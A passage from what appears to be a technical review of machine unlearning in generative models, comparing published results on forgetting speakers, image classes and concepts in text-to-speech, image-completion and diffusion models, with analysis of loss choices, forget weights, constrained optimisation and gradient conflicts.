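| Original model | 0.657 | 0.678 | 3.36% | 0.925 | – |
| Sample-guided | 0.106 | 0.290 | 3.70% | 0.959 | 48 hours |
| Teacher-guided | 0.510 | 0.549 | 4.03% | 0.933 | 430 hours |
| TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | 3.25% | 0.929 | None |

Teacher-guided unlearning reduced the similarity of forgotten speakers by only 22%, compared with 76% in the earlier study on VoiceBox. The sample-guided method hid those speakers much better, but the model also lost most of its ability to copy anyone else. Lee and colleagues conclude that it was producing random voices for everybody. The method's spk-ZRF score for other speakers also rose, from 0.908 to 0.935.

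The two studies used different models, training data and speaker-recognition networks, so the cause is unclear. Teacher-guided unlearning may depend on features of VoiceBox, or the adapted version may have needed different settings. Either way, its success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on others. Its long training time probably comes from generating a new target for each forget-set example, since each target took 32 network evaluations in the VoiceBox experiments.

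TruS also left forgotten speakers fairly recognisable, with similarity down by 27%. It scored perfectly on other speakers because it only acts when the requested voice is on a list, so the provider must keep a voice profile of everyone who has opted out. Anyone who obtains the model can run it without TruS, whereas relabelling at least changes the model's parameters.

Lee and colleagues present TruS as the first method to handle people who were not in the training data, and write that the relabelling methods can't. For ten such speakers, TruS reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488. But Kim and colleagues had already tested relabelling on a speaker from outside VoiceBox's training data, and similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.157 with the sample-guided method and to 0.186 with the teacher-guided one. TruS is still much quicker to apply, because relabelling needs recordings of the new person and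 more training for each request.

### Longer lists of forgotten voices

A public service might receive far more than ten requests to forget a speaker. In *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero Shot Text to Speech*, Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) compared filters with methods that change the model's parameters, using 1, 15 and 100 forgotten speakers. The methods achieved strong privacy for up to 15 speakers but worked less well at 100 because the voices overlapped too much.

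Average scores can also hide individual failures. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026), another version of the same work, reports that the worst cases remained unsolved when the model had to forget several speakers. The narrator would care about her own score, and one person in a group of ten could still be easy to recognise even if the group's average is 0.169.

As the list of forgotten speakers grows, more users will sound like someone on it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person's voice could restrict the model for others who sound similar. They found little sign of this in a test with ten forgotten speakers, but the overlap at 100 suggests that it could become a practical limit.

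## Noise and retained-sample targets compared in image-to-image models

Two studies, by Li and colleagues (ICLR 2024) and Feng and colleagues (ICLR 2025), have tested noise and retained-sample targets on the same kinds of image model. They disagree about when retained samples make a model forget. Each study used the two targets as baselines for its own new method, so neither was designed to compare the targets with each other.

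### Two similar experiments

Both teams tested a masked autoencoder, VQ-GAN and a diffusion model, using ImageNet and Places-365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They drew 100 ImageNet classes and 50 Places-365 classes at random for each of the forget and retain sets.

Li and colleagues ran the diffusion model on Places-365 and the other two models on ImageNet, and Feng and colleagues appear to have done the same. The forget set was 250,000 pictures of scenes for the diffusion model and 10,000 ImageNet pictures for the others. If a target works on the diffusion model and fails on VQ-GAN, the cause could be the data or the loss.

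The table gives FID on the forget set, then on the retain set. Unlearning should raise the first number and barely change the second. "Embedded noise" is Li and colleagues' proposed method, which trains the encoder to give forget-set images the embeddings of noise. Their scores are for a missing square of 8 × 8 patches (128 × 128 pixels).

| Model | Study | Original | Gradient ascent | Noise target | Retained-sample target | Embedded noise |
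|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | Li and colleagues | 84.1 / 56.7 | 112.6 / 75.8 | 136.5 / 60.4 | 145.3 / 72.8 | 153.0 / 59.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | Feng and colleagues | 16.3 / 14.9 | 129.5 / 85.1 | 135.5 / 87.1 | 149.8 / 103.7 | 40.6 / 33.9 |
| VQ-GAN | Li and colleagues | 14.4 / 14.4 | 115.2 / 16.9 | 79.5 / 14.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 83.4 / 15.0 |
| VQ-GAN | Feng and colleagues | 21.8 / 18.2 | 23.5 / 17.9 | 103.6 / 47.0 | 106.0 / 46.3 | 93.2 / 86.9 |
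| Diffusion | Li and colleagues | 14.6 / 12.2 | 45.7 / 34.1 | 36.9 / 14.7 | 104.7 / 23.1 | 107.9 / 13.4 |
| Diffusion | Feng and colleagues | 82.1 / 81.5 | 95.9 / 98.7 | 126.0 / 121.6 | 86.1 / 89.2 | 129.2 / 98.8 |

### The reversal

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, retained-sample targets raised the forget-set FID from 14.6 to 104.7 on the diffusion model, but only from 14.4 to 23.3 on VQ-GAN. Feng and colleagues found the opposite, with FID rising only from 82.1 to 86.1 on their diffusion model but from 21.8 to 106.0 on VQ-GAN. A developer who had read only Li and colleagues' earlier paper would use retained samples for a diffusion model and avoid them for VQ-GAN, while one who had read only the later paper would avoid them for the diffusion model and see no reason to avoid them for VQ-GAN.

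CLIP similarity on the forget set also reverses between the two studies, so the reversal is not specific to FID. On the diffusion model, CLIP similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.69 in the earlier study and from 0.89 to 0.87 in the later one. On VQ-GAN, it fell from 0.77 to 0.74 in the earlier study and from 0.78 to 0.47 in the later one. The inception scores follow the same pattern.

The two studies also conflict on gradient ascent and embedded noise. On VQ-GAN, gradient ascent produced the most forgetting of any method in the earlier study and almost none in the later one, by Feng and colleagues. On the masked autoencoder, embedded noise produced the most forgetting in the earlier study, which introduced the method, and the least in the later one. On VQ-GAN, embedded noise hardly affected the retain set in the earlier study but raised the retain-set FID from 18.2 to 86.9 in the later one.

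Noise targets gave steadier results on two of the models. They raised the forget-set FID to about 136 on the masked autoencoder in both studies, and to 79.5 and 103.6 on VQ-GAN. They were less selective on diffusion models, where quality fell by about the same amount on both the forget and retain sets. When Li and colleagues removed a smaller square of 4 × 4 patches, noise targets raised the forget-set FID from 6.0 to 18.5 and the retain-set FID from 7.8 to 19.6. In Feng and colleagues' diffusion model, the two FIDs rose by 44 and 40 points.

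The 4 × 4 result is also odd because, after training on noise targets, retain-set FID was higher for the small gap (19.6) than for the large one (14.7). A smaller gap should be easier to fill, and the original model's retain-set FID does fall from 12.2 to 7.8 when the gap shrinks. Li and colleagues may have trained a separate model for each size, in which case chance differences between runs could be large. Neither study gives error bars.

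### Where the studies agree

The masked autoencoder gives the clearest agreement. The earlier calculation implies that both targets should train it to produce a nearly grey patch, so they should score about the same. In the earlier study they scored 136.5 and 145.3 on the forget set with the large gap, and 44.3 and 47.5 on the one with the small gap. In the later study they scored 135.5 and 149.8. The CLIP similarities for the two targets never differ by more than 0.01.

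Retained-sample targets scored slightly higher on the forget set each time but did more harm to the retain set. With the large gap, Li and colleagues measured a retain-set FID of 72.8 after retained-sample targets and 60.4 after noise. This damage must be what they mean by writing that retained-sample targets "cannot generalize" to the masked autoencoder, since the model clearly did forget. Noise looks like the better choice for this kind of model in both papers.

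Both papers also find that noise targets make VQ-GAN forget, but they report different losses of output quality on the retain set. Its FID rose from 14.4 to 14.8 in one paper and from 18.2 to 47.0 in the other.

On diffusion models, embedded noise did better than noise targets on both sets in both papers. The margin on the forget set was large in the earlier study (107.9 against 36.9) and small in the later one (129.2 against 126.0). But on the other models, Feng and colleagues found that embedded noise produced less forgetting than noise targets.

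### Crop size, classes and scoring

A difference in crop size probably doesn't explain the reversal. Feng and colleagues say their main test crops 50% of the image from the centre. Elsewhere they equate a 25% crop with one-sixteenth of the image, which suggests that the percentage refers to the length of each side. A 50% crop would then remove a quarter of the area, the same as 8 × 8 patches in a 256 × 256 image. Another of their captions contradicts this, but the pattern in the earlier study holds at both crop sizes. With the smaller crop, retained-sample targets raised the forget-set FID from 6.0 to 35.1 on the diffusion model, but only from 7.8 to 10.3 on VQ-GAN.

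The teams drew their classes separately, and the draw can shift FID considerably. Before any unlearning, the original masked autoencoder of Li and colleagues scored 84.1 on one set of 100 classes and 56.7 on the other. But for the draw to turn a rise of 9 points into one of 84, it would have to change how training works, not just the starting score.

The raw scores are also hard to compare because the original models differ between the studies. On the forget set, the masked autoencoder scored 84.1 in the earlier study and 16.3 in the later one. The later study's table lists a central crop for every model, but according to an appendix, Feng and colleagues tested the masked autoencoder on pictures with half the patches hidden at random. Visible patches scattered across the picture give the model more information for filling in the rest, which could explain the lower score.

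Their diffusion model has the opposite problem, with a retain-set FID of 81.5 before unlearning, against 12.2 in the earlier study. The completions can't have been that much worse, because their CLIP similarity to the real pictures was 0.91, slightly higher than the earlier study's 0.88. A more likely cause is a small test sample, which inflates FID. Feng and colleagues set aside 500 validation pictures per class, which should have been enough, but they may have scored fewer because generating all 25,000 for each set with a diffusion model is slow.

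Whatever the cause, small differences in this column mean little. One of their unlearned diffusion models has a retain-set FID of 73.0, better than the original's 81.5, even though its CLIP similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.84. Their method trains the model to reproduce the original's completions of retained pictures, so it has no obvious way to improve on them. This unexplained improvement of 8.5 points is more than twice the 4-point rise in forget-set FID from retained-sample targets. CLIP similarity and the inception score also hardly changed with those targets, which is stronger evidence that they failed.

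Feng and colleagues also give two sets of scores for what appears to be the same unlearned diffusion model. One table has 225.05 on the forget set and 155.42 on the retain set, while another has 165.05 and 95.42, each exactly 60 lower. An error in one of the tables seems more likely than a new run for the paper's 2025 revision, because a new run would hardly leave the decimals unchanged. The baselines may be unaffected, but their scores deserve some caution too.

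### Training length and the missing retain term

The two teams used the same learning rates but trained for different lengths of time. Li and colleagues trained VQ-GAN for five epochs with a batch size of 64. Feng and colleagues report ten epochs with a batch size of 16, which is about eight times as many updates if they used a single GPU. On the same assumption, Feng and colleagues trained their diffusion model for about five times as many updates as Li and colleagues did.

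Longer training could explain why retained samples made VQ-GAN forget in the later study and why they did more harm to the retain set. It can't explain the results for the diffusion model, which trained for longer and forgot less. It also can't explain the gradient ascent result on VQ-GAN, because more ascent steps should have done more damage, but the model barely changed.

The two studies may also have used different losses. Li and colleagues included a retain term in every baseline. Feng and colleagues describe embedded noise as the noise baseline plus a loss on the retain set. Taken literally, this means that their noise baseline had no retain term, and the same may be true of their other baselines. Without that term, nothing in the loss would preserve output quality on the retained pictures. This would explain why noise targets raised the masked autoencoder's retain-set FID from 14.9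 to 87.1 in their study, but only from 56.7 to 60.4 in Li and colleagues' study.

Another problem is that Li and colleagues gave every baseline the forget weight of 0.25 that they had chosen for their own method. The losses are on different scales, so the same weight can change a model a lot under one loss and barely at all under another. Retained-sample targets might have made their VQ-GAN forget at a higher weight, but Li and colleagues don't report trying one.

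Mislabelling would also explain part of the conflict. If Feng and colleagues had swapped the VQ-GAN scores of gradient ascent and retained-sample targets, the corrected forget-set scores would be 106.0 and 23.5, close to the 115.2 and 23.3 in the earlier study. However, there is no direct evidence of a swap, and their discussion of gradient ascent matches the table. A swap would also not explain the diffusion results.

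### What the losses would predict

For VQ-GAN, the outcome depends on which loss the teams actually used. Under the adversarial loss printed in Li and colleagues' paper, training on retained-sample targets does little to make the model forget when the discriminator isn't given the border, which matches their result.

Under the cross-entropy loss in the MAGE code, forgetting should be strong, as Feng and colleagues found. They say only that the baseline minimises the training loss with retained samples as the true values, which is consistent with either loss. The VQ-GAN half of the reversal could therefore come from differences between two implementations of the same-named baseline.

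In the later study, the two targets gave nearly the same results on all three measures and both sets, which counts against this explanation. CLIP similarity on the forget set, for example, was 0.49 with noise and 0.47 with retained samples. Under cross-entropy, the outputs should have differed, with noise producing static and retained samples producing recognisable pieces of photographs. Perhaps both runs damaged the model's output in a similar way before the model could learn the specific target.

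For diffusion models, the calculation predicts that noise targets will produce static if the noise replaces only the clean image. Static should score about as high as the output from embedded noise, which was static and scored 107.9. Noise targets scored only 36.9 in the same study, and CLIP similarity stayed at 0.80. Most completions must therefore still have resembled the originals, and training apparently stopped well short of the optimum.

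The other reading of the printed formula, in which noise replaces the whole mixture, could explain why results on the retain set also got worse. At the noisiest steps, a mixture made from a retained picture is almost pure noise, and the right prediction is nearly the same as the mixture. The forget term would also give the model pure noise, but the best prediction there would be 0. The model could satisfy both terms only by using the border to tell the sets apart. Until it learned to do so, training on each term would partly reverse what the model had learned from the other.

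Retained samples should lead a diffusion model to draw a sharp picture like the retained ones, and the 104.7 in the earlier study is consistent with that. But the result may be fragile, because forgetting depends on the noisiest steps, where the model has to rely on the border to predict the picture. At the other steps, the retained picture is visible in the mixture that the model receives, so the original model can probably predict the noise fairly well already and has little left to learn from the forget term. If the two teams sampled the noisiest steps at different rates, one model could forget while the other hardly changed.

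### A partial rerun

Varshney and Torra reran several of the baselines on VQ-GAN and a diffusion model. Theirs seems to be the only later rerun, but it leaves out retained-sample targets, so it can't settle the reversal directly.

On VQ-GAN with the large gap, their results support the earlier study. Noise targets scored 78.8 on the forget set and 14.8 on the retain set, and embedded noise scored 82.9 and 14.9. All four scores are within a point of those Li and colleagues reported. Gradient ascent again produced strong forgetting, at 138.8, so the 23.5 in the later study looks like the exception.

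Varshney and Torra write that they measured FID against the original model's output, while the earlier scores are distances from real photographs. Two different reference sets would be unlikely to give such similar scores, so Varshney and Torra probably used real photographs as well. They may also have used the same code and classes, in which case the agreement is only weak evidence that another implementation would give the same result. One baseline, Random Encoder, did not replicate. It uses raw noise as the target for the embedding, and it scored 72.8 on the forget set in the earlier study and 14.5 in the rerun.

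Varshney and Torra tested noise targets on the diffusion model twice at each crop size. The first test used ordinary pictures. For the second, they first trained the model on forget-set pictures with a row of plus signs in the centre, to check whether the signs came back after unlearning.

| Missing area | Forget-set pictures | FID, forget set | FID, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 patches | Ordinary | 16.6 | 11.7 |
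| 4 × 4 patches | With plus signs | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 8 × 8 patches | Ordinary | 51.5 | 33.7 |
| 8 × 8 patches | With plus signs | 54.6 | 12.6 |

The two versions have similar forget-set scores, but with the large gap their retain-set scores were 33.7 and 12.6. The harm that noise targets do to a diffusion model's other completions therefore seems to vary considerably between setups, and a single run is a poor guide to it. With the large gap, embedded noise again did better on ordinary pictures, with scores of 113.7 on the forget set and 17.8 on the retain set.

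The VQ-GAN half of the reversal could be resolved quickly, since an unlearning run like those of Li and colleagues takes only about an hour. A researcher could train the same released model on retained samples twice, with the same choice of classes, using the adversarial loss in one run and cross-entropy on tokens in the other. If only the cross-entropy run made the model forget, the choice of loss would be enough to explain why the two papers disagree about VQ-GAN.

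## Setting the balance between forgetting and output quality

### The forget weight

The simplest way to control how strongly a model forgets is to change the forget weight α, which multiplies the forget term in the loss. Li and colleagues trained VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder with their embedded-noise method at seven weights from 0.01 to 1, then scored the models' completions of a 128 × 128 pixel gap. The table gives the FID for five of the weights.

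| Forget weight | VQ-GAN, forget set | VQ-GAN, retain set | Masked autoencoder, forget set | Masked autoencoder, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101.2 | 90.8 | 179.0 | 113.6 |
| 0.05 | 169.4 | 91.6 | 198.6 | 113.2 |
| 0.1 | 179.5 | 92.0 | 205.1 | 113.9 |
| 0.25 | 183.4 | 92.7 | 213.0 | 115.9 |
| 1 | 184.6 | 94.7 | 213.0 | 116.7 |

On VQ-GAN, forget-set FID rises steeply between weights of 0.01 and 0.05, reaches 183 at 0.25 and then levels off. Retain-set FID stays between 91 and 95 throughout. Li and colleagues chose 0.25 for their other experiments, but any weight from 0.1 to 0.5 would apparently have worked about as well.

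These scores come from the small sample of 500 images, which inflates FID, so they can't be compared with the main results. Some other setting must have differed too, because CLIP similarity on the retain set is 0.65 for VQ-GAN here but 0.74 in the main results at the same weight. A small sample doesn't bias CLIP similarity, which is an average over individual images. The sweep shows that the weight hardly changes the damage to retained images, but it doesn't show how large that damage is because it has no score for the original model.

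The flat response probably comes from the method's design. The retain term measures how far the encoder has moved from the original. That distance is zero when training starts, so only the forget term moves the parameters at first, whatever its weight. AdamW, the optimiser Li and colleagues used for these models, also divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small weight barely shortens the first steps. The weight starts to matter once the encoder has moved and the retain term pulls it back.

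Other losses may respond differently. In the noise-target and retained-sample baselines, the retain term is the model's ordinary training loss, which is not zero at the start. Li and colleagues did not report a sweep for those baselines or for the diffusion model.

### A limit on the forget loss

A forget weight says little about how much forgetting it will produce, so Feng and colleagues let the developer set a limit on the forget loss instead. Write R for the retain loss, F for the forget loss and θ for the model's parameters. The problem is then

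minimise R(θ) subject to F(θ) ≤ ε

F compares the new model's forget-set completions with the original model's completions of noise, while R compares the two models' completions of retained pictures. A smaller ε requires more forgetting. Feng and colleagues put the limit on forgetting rather than quality because they expect the law to prioritize forgetting.

Their goal is a Pareto optimal model, which means that no other model does at least as well on both losses and better on one. Usually many models are Pareto optimal, each with a different compromise between the two losses, and together they form the Pareto front.

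A limit on the forget loss can select compromises that no weight can. Suppose only three models were possible. Model A has a forget loss of 0 and a retain loss of 10, model B has 6 and 6, and model C has 10 and 0. All three are Pareto optimal. With forget weight α, their total losses are 10, 6 + 6α and 10α. B would need α below 2/3 to beat A and above 1.5 to beat C, so no weight selects it. A limit of ε = 6 selects B, because C exceeds the limit and A has a higher retain loss.

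### One step of the constrained method

At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the retain loss, g_R, and the gradient of the forget loss, g_F. It then moves the parameters a short distance against the direction

v = g_R + m·g_F, with m = max( 0, (d − g_R·g_F) / ‖g_F‖² )

Here d is the rate at which the forget loss has to fall. Of all directions that meet this requirement, v is the closest to g_R, the direction that training on the retain term alone would use. If g_R already meets the requirement, the multiplier m is 0 and the forget gradient adds nothing to v.

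Take a model with two parameters, a retain gradient of (1, 0) and a forget gradient of (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, so the two terms conflict, and a step that used only the retain gradient would raise the forget loss. Suppose the required decrease d is 1.25. The squared length of the forget gradient is also 1.25, so

m = (1.25 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.4

v = (1, 0) + 1.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.3, 1.4)

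The dot product of v with the forget gradient is 1.25, exactly the required decrease, and the dot product of v with the retain gradient is 0.3. Both losses therefore fall for a small enough step, but the retain loss falls less than a third as fast as it would without the constraint.

A stricter requirement would change this. With these gradients, the retain loss rises whenever d is above 2. To find the strictest model, Feng and colleagues set d to a constant c times a power of the length of g_F, and a power of 2 worked best. The example is the case c = 1. With this choice, v becomes

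v = (g_R with its component along g_F removed) + c·g_F

provided that m is positive. The constant c is thus a forget weight under another name. Feng and colleagues set it to 1 for the diffusion model, 5 for the masked autoencoder and 10 for VQ-GAN. With c = 5, the example gives v = (−1.7, 5.4), and the retain loss rises.

The formulas in their convergence analysis also contradict the accompanying text. For power δ and training time t, the formulas give a convergence rate of 1/t^(1/δ) for the forget loss and 1/t^(1/2 − 1/(2δ)) for the retain loss. A higher power therefore slows forgetting and speeds up recovery on the retain set, but the text describes the opposite.

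### From the strictest setting to the loosest

The developer first needs to know which values of ε are possible. Feng and colleagues find the lower end of the range by reducing the forget loss as far as possible, and the upper end by swapping the two losses so that the retain loss has priority. They then train models with ε at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way between the ends. During these runs, the required decrease in the forget loss depends on how far it is above ε. If the forget loss drops below ε, the algorithm allows it to rise again.

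The table gives their FID scores for the masked autoencoder and VQ-GAN.

| Setting | Masked autoencoder, forget set | Masked autoencoder, retain set | VQ-GAN, forget set | VQ-GAN, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 154.6 | 68.5 | 139.2 | 26.4 |
| 25% | 85.4 | 59.1 | 130.7 | 24.6 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 51.0 | 123.3 | 22.7 |
| 75% | 42.5 | 31.8 | 116.6 | 20.6 |
| Loosest | 31.3 | 25.8 | 109.3 | 20.3 |
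| Original model | 16.3 | 14.9 | 21.8 | 18.2 |

The control works in the intended direction on both models, but its effect is uneven across the range. On the masked autoencoder, loosening the strictest setting by a quarter of the range loses more than half of the difference in forget-set FID and recovers less than a quarter of the difference on the retain set. A developer who cares about forgetting would therefore have little reason to move from the strictest setting to the next one. On VQ-GAN, even the loosest setting produces strong forgetting and worsens the retain-set score by about 2 points. The strictest setting adds 30 points of forgetting but worsens the retain-set score by another 6 points.

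On the diffusion model, CLIP similarity on the forget set rose from 0.55 at the strictest setting to 0.77 at the loosest, compared with 0.89 for the original model. The diffusion model's FID scores are less reliable, for the reasons given in the comparison of baselines.

The loosest setting should not harm output quality on the retain set. The retain loss, R, measures distance from the original model's completions, so it is zero for the original model, and any model at that end of the range should match the original on retained pictures. But the masked autoencoder has a retain-set FID of 25.8 there, compared with 14.9 for the original. Part of this gap may arise because Feng and colleagues train on one set of pictures and test on another. Training may also not have reached the end of the range.

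The abstract describes every solution in the range as "theoretically guaranteed with Pareto optimality", but the proofs assume that both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) near the solution, which neural network losses generally are not. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the guarantee weakens without convexity. The solution may then be only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model is better on both losses but another could match it on one and beat it on the other. Or it may be a point from which no small step improves both losses, even though a much better model exists further away.

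Two more papers use constraints. *SAUL* (2026) minimises the retain loss while requiring the chosen forget-side loss to stay above a threshold. This sets how badly the model must do on the forget set, whereas Feng and colleagues constrain how closely it must match a replacement. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) looks at every step for the update that does the least estimated harm to the retain set while improving forgetting by a specified amount. It does not require convex losses. It also offers a test that a developer can run before unlearning starts. If the result is above a certain threshold, any small update that improves forgetting must make the model worse on the retain set.

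### When the two gradients conflict

If the retain and forget gradients point in opposing directions, each term undoes part of what the other has achieved. The constrained method deals with this conflict when it occurs. In 2025, Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, proposed a loss that steers training towards parameters where the conflict is smaller. They call the method LUR, and its loss is

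R(θ) + F(θ − a·g_R)

The forget loss is computed not at the current parameters but at the point the model would reach after a small step of size a on the retain loss. For small a, this is approximately

R(θ) + F(θ) − a·(g_R·g_F)

The last term lowers the loss as the dot product between the gradients increases, so training favours parameters where a step that helps one goal also helps the other. In the two-parameter example, the dot product is −0.5, so the term would add to the loss. In the experiments on classifiers, the best step size was 0.01. Larger steps made training unstable, while with very small ones the method behaved like an ordinary sum of the two losses.

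For diffusion models, LUR is a form of relabelling, since its forget loss trains the model to predict the same noise for the forgotten class as for a different class. After Patel and Qiu used it to make a CIFAR-10 diffusion model forget a class, a classifier found no images of that class in the output. FID on the remaining classes was 9.76, compared with 11.25 for SalUn, which relabels but updates only selected weights, and 11.69 for a retrained model. They also made Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, forget ten kinds of object, one at a time. The average FID was 0.98 with LUR and 1.22 with SalUn, and both methods removed more than 99.8% of the unwanted images.

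These results show good image quality, but a lower FID than the retrained model's is not evidence that a method comes closer to that model. SalUn and LUR also differ in more than how they handle conflicts, so Patel and Qiu's own comparison of LUR with a plain sum of the two losses is a fairer test. They report a distinct advantage for LUR in that comparison.

Patel and Qiu's results on classifiers, where they used gradient ascent instead of relabelling, were mixed. They measured the average gap from a retrained model over four accuracy and privacy scores. When the model had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.89 percentage points for LUR and 2.15 for SalUn. For a random 50%, it was 2.62 for LUR and 2.18 for SalUn, even though Patel and Qiu describe LUR in the text as consistently the best at 50%.

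Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, instead add a penalty for any overlap between the gradients:

L = R(θ) + β·( g_R·g_F / (‖g_R‖·‖g_F‖) )²

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradients are at right angles, the penalty is zero and a small step on the retain loss barely changes the forget loss. This method does not relabel. Its g_F is the gradient of the original loss on the forget set, and the method's own loss has no forget term, so a relabelling version would have to add one.

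Mandal and Gottwald compared UNO with gradient surgery, which removes the component of one gradient that lies along the other. They used small image generators called variational autoencoders and timed each method until fewer than 2% of generated images belonged to the forgotten class. To forget the digit 1 on MNIST, UNO took 0.019 seconds, or about two updates at 0.011 seconds each, while gradient surgery took 3.094 seconds. Both kept FID near 23, close to the original model's 20.7. Gradient ascent was as fast as UNO but raised FID to 612.

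Surgery may have been slow because it left almost nothing to train on. When a model has finished training, its overall loss can't fall much further, so the gradients from the retain and forget sets nearly cancel once they are weighted by the size of each set. The retain gradient then points almost directly away from the forget gradient. The version of surgery that Mandal and Gottwald timed removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, which at that point is nearly all of it.

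As with redaction in unconditional generators, nobody chose what replaced the forgotten images. The 1s most often became 8s, followed by 3s. UNO made a larger model trained on celebrity faces forget male faces, but it also exaggerated feminine features in faces that were already female, and the changed faces smiled more broadly. The larger of Mandal and Gottwald's two models had 8.7 million parameters, which is not large by current standards.

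LUR and UNO both differentiate through a gradient, so each update needs more computation than one that only combines two gradients. A UNO update took about 1.6 times as long as a gradient surgery update. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) combined another conflict-avoiding method with two existing techniques for erasing concepts from image generators, and reports improvements on every measure of forgetting and quality.

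### Stopping early

Training length also affects this balance, but it is often set arbitrarily. Li and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of passes over the data. A developer can instead stop when a measurement on the forget set reaches a chosen level.

Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, use a stopping rule for the forget term while making models smaller and unlearning at the same time. They first remove the parameters that seem most important for the forget set and least important for everything else, then train the remaining network. For image generators, the forget term is active from halfway through this training until 90% of the way, or until the mean squared error per pixel on the forget set exceeds 0.2, if that happens sooner. The model then trains on the retain set alone, which gives it time to recover.

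They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 diffusion models by comparing each model's FID with that of a model retrained without the forgotten class and then reduced in the same way. For cats, the difference was 0.13 with early stopping and 6.64 without it. For horses, the figures were 0.04 and 8.41.

These figures probably overstate how much relabelling would gain from the rule, because PruneForget's forget term is gradient ascent, which has no minimum. Early stopping also poses a risk for relabelling that is less obvious with ascent. If a masked autoencoder is stopped halfway to grey, a pixel error of 0.2 could look like successful forgetting even though the output still shows a faint but recognisable garden. A rule for relabelling would need to measure whether the original can still be recognised.

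For classifiers, Tai and colleagues reduce the forget weight gradually instead of cutting it off. The weight shrinks as the loss on the forget set grows, reaches zero when that loss equals the loss of a uniform guess, and stays at zero afterwards. When the model had to forget a random half of CIFAR-10, this narrowed the average gap to the retrained and reduced model from 0.12 to 0.06 percentage points. Both gaps are small, so the evidence for a changing weight is weaker than the evidence for early stopping.

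### When the retain set is missing

All these controls require the retain set, but a company may have deleted its training data, or its data policy may forbid reusing it. Li and colleagues tested replacing the retain set with pictures from other classes. For ImageNet they drew substitutes from the 800 classes in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and for Places-365 from the remaining 265. They used as many substitutes as forget-set pictures. The table gives FID for the 128 × 128 pixel gap.

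| Model | Forget set, real retain data | Forget set, substitutes | Retain set, real retain data | Retain set, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 107.9 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| VQ-GAN | 83.4 | 69.7 | 15.0 | 17.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 153.0 | 133.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 |

Li and colleagues describe the effect of replacing real retain data with substitutes as a slight drop in performance. That description fits the masked autoencoder but understates the effect on the diffusion model. The diffusion model's retain-set FID, originally 12.2, rose by 1.2 points with real retain data and by 5.7 with substitutes. Its forget-set FID rose by 93 points with real data but only 61 with substitutes. Li and colleagues don't explain why changing the retain data should weaken forgetting so much.

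Substitutes can work because the retain term in this method only trains the encoder to represent a picture as the original encoder did. Almost any picture can be used for this, but results should be better if the substitutes resemble the pictures that users will ask the model to complete.

Feng and colleagues replaced their real retain data with substitutes in steps of 20% and found little change in FID. With substitutes only, the masked autoencoder's forget-set FID was 147.3, against 154.6 with real data, and its retain-set FID was almost the same. On VQ-GAN, forget-set FID rose from 139.2 to 147.2, which suggests more forgetting, but CLIP similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.62, which suggests less. Most of that change came when the share of real data fell from 80% to 60%. The completions were apparently closer to the real pictures in meaning but not in image statistics.

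A company that has kept only a few pictures can repeat them during unlearning. Li and colleagues reduced the retain set from 100 pictures per class to as few as one, and repeated the remaining pictures to keep the retain and forget sets balanced. They report only a small loss of performance, even with one picture per class.

*Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* uses the original generator, instead of real retain data, as the reference for what the new generator should produce. Its loss heavily penalizes outputs in the region to be forgotten. The loss also allows the new generator's distribution to differ from the original's, so the new generator can produce other outputs instead.

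Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their method still needs access to the pictures the model is meant to forget. If the company had already deleted the photographer's picture from its servers, she would have to supply it again before the model could unlearn it.

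## Relabelling in class-conditional and text-to-image diffusion models

When a diffusion model generates from a class label or a prompt, the developer can keep the label "aeroplane" and change the picture paired with it, or keep the aeroplane picture and train the model to treat it as something else. The forget set is usually a whole class, a person or an artist's style. To measure forgetting, researchers generate new pictures and use a separate classifier to check them for the forgotten class, person or style. Most of the experiments use small CIFAR-10 models or Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022.

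### The random-label loss

As before, u is the mixture of picture and noise, and γ is the noise in it. Write f(u, c) for the noise that the model predicts under condition c. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, carried random labels over from classifiers to diffusion models with the loss

L = E‖f(u_z, c′) − f(u_z, c)‖² + β · E‖γ − f(u_x, c_x)‖²

Here u_z is a noisy forget-set picture with its own label c, and c′ is a different label. The second average is the model's ordinary training loss on a noisy retained picture u_x with its correct label c_x. β multiplies this retain term, so a larger β puts less emphasis on forgetting.

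At each step, the developer adds noise to a picture of an aeroplane and runs the model on it twice, once with the label "aeroplane" and once with another label, such as "car". Training reduces the difference between the two predictions. In the printed formula, both predictions come from the model being trained, so the loss would also fall if the model learned to associate "car" with aeroplanes. The retain term counteracts this by including pictures of real cars labelled "car".

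The text around the formula describes a different procedure, in which the developer pairs the forgotten label with a picture from another class. The forget term would then be ‖γ − f(u_x, c)‖², with, for example, a car in the mixture and "aeroplane" as the label. Both versions teach the model to draw c′ if it is always the same class, but they lead to different results if c′ is random.

The single pixel used earlier shows why. Suppose it is always 0.9 in one retained class and always −0.7 in another. If the developer pairs the forgotten label with pictures from both classes, the model settles on 0.9 or −0.7 during sampling, as calculated before. If the developer matches predictions, the targets are the model's estimates of the clean pixel under the two retained labels, which are 0.9 and −0.7 whatever the mixture. Training with squared error on both targets makes the estimate under the forgotten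 label their average, 0.1, at every step, so the output is a blend.

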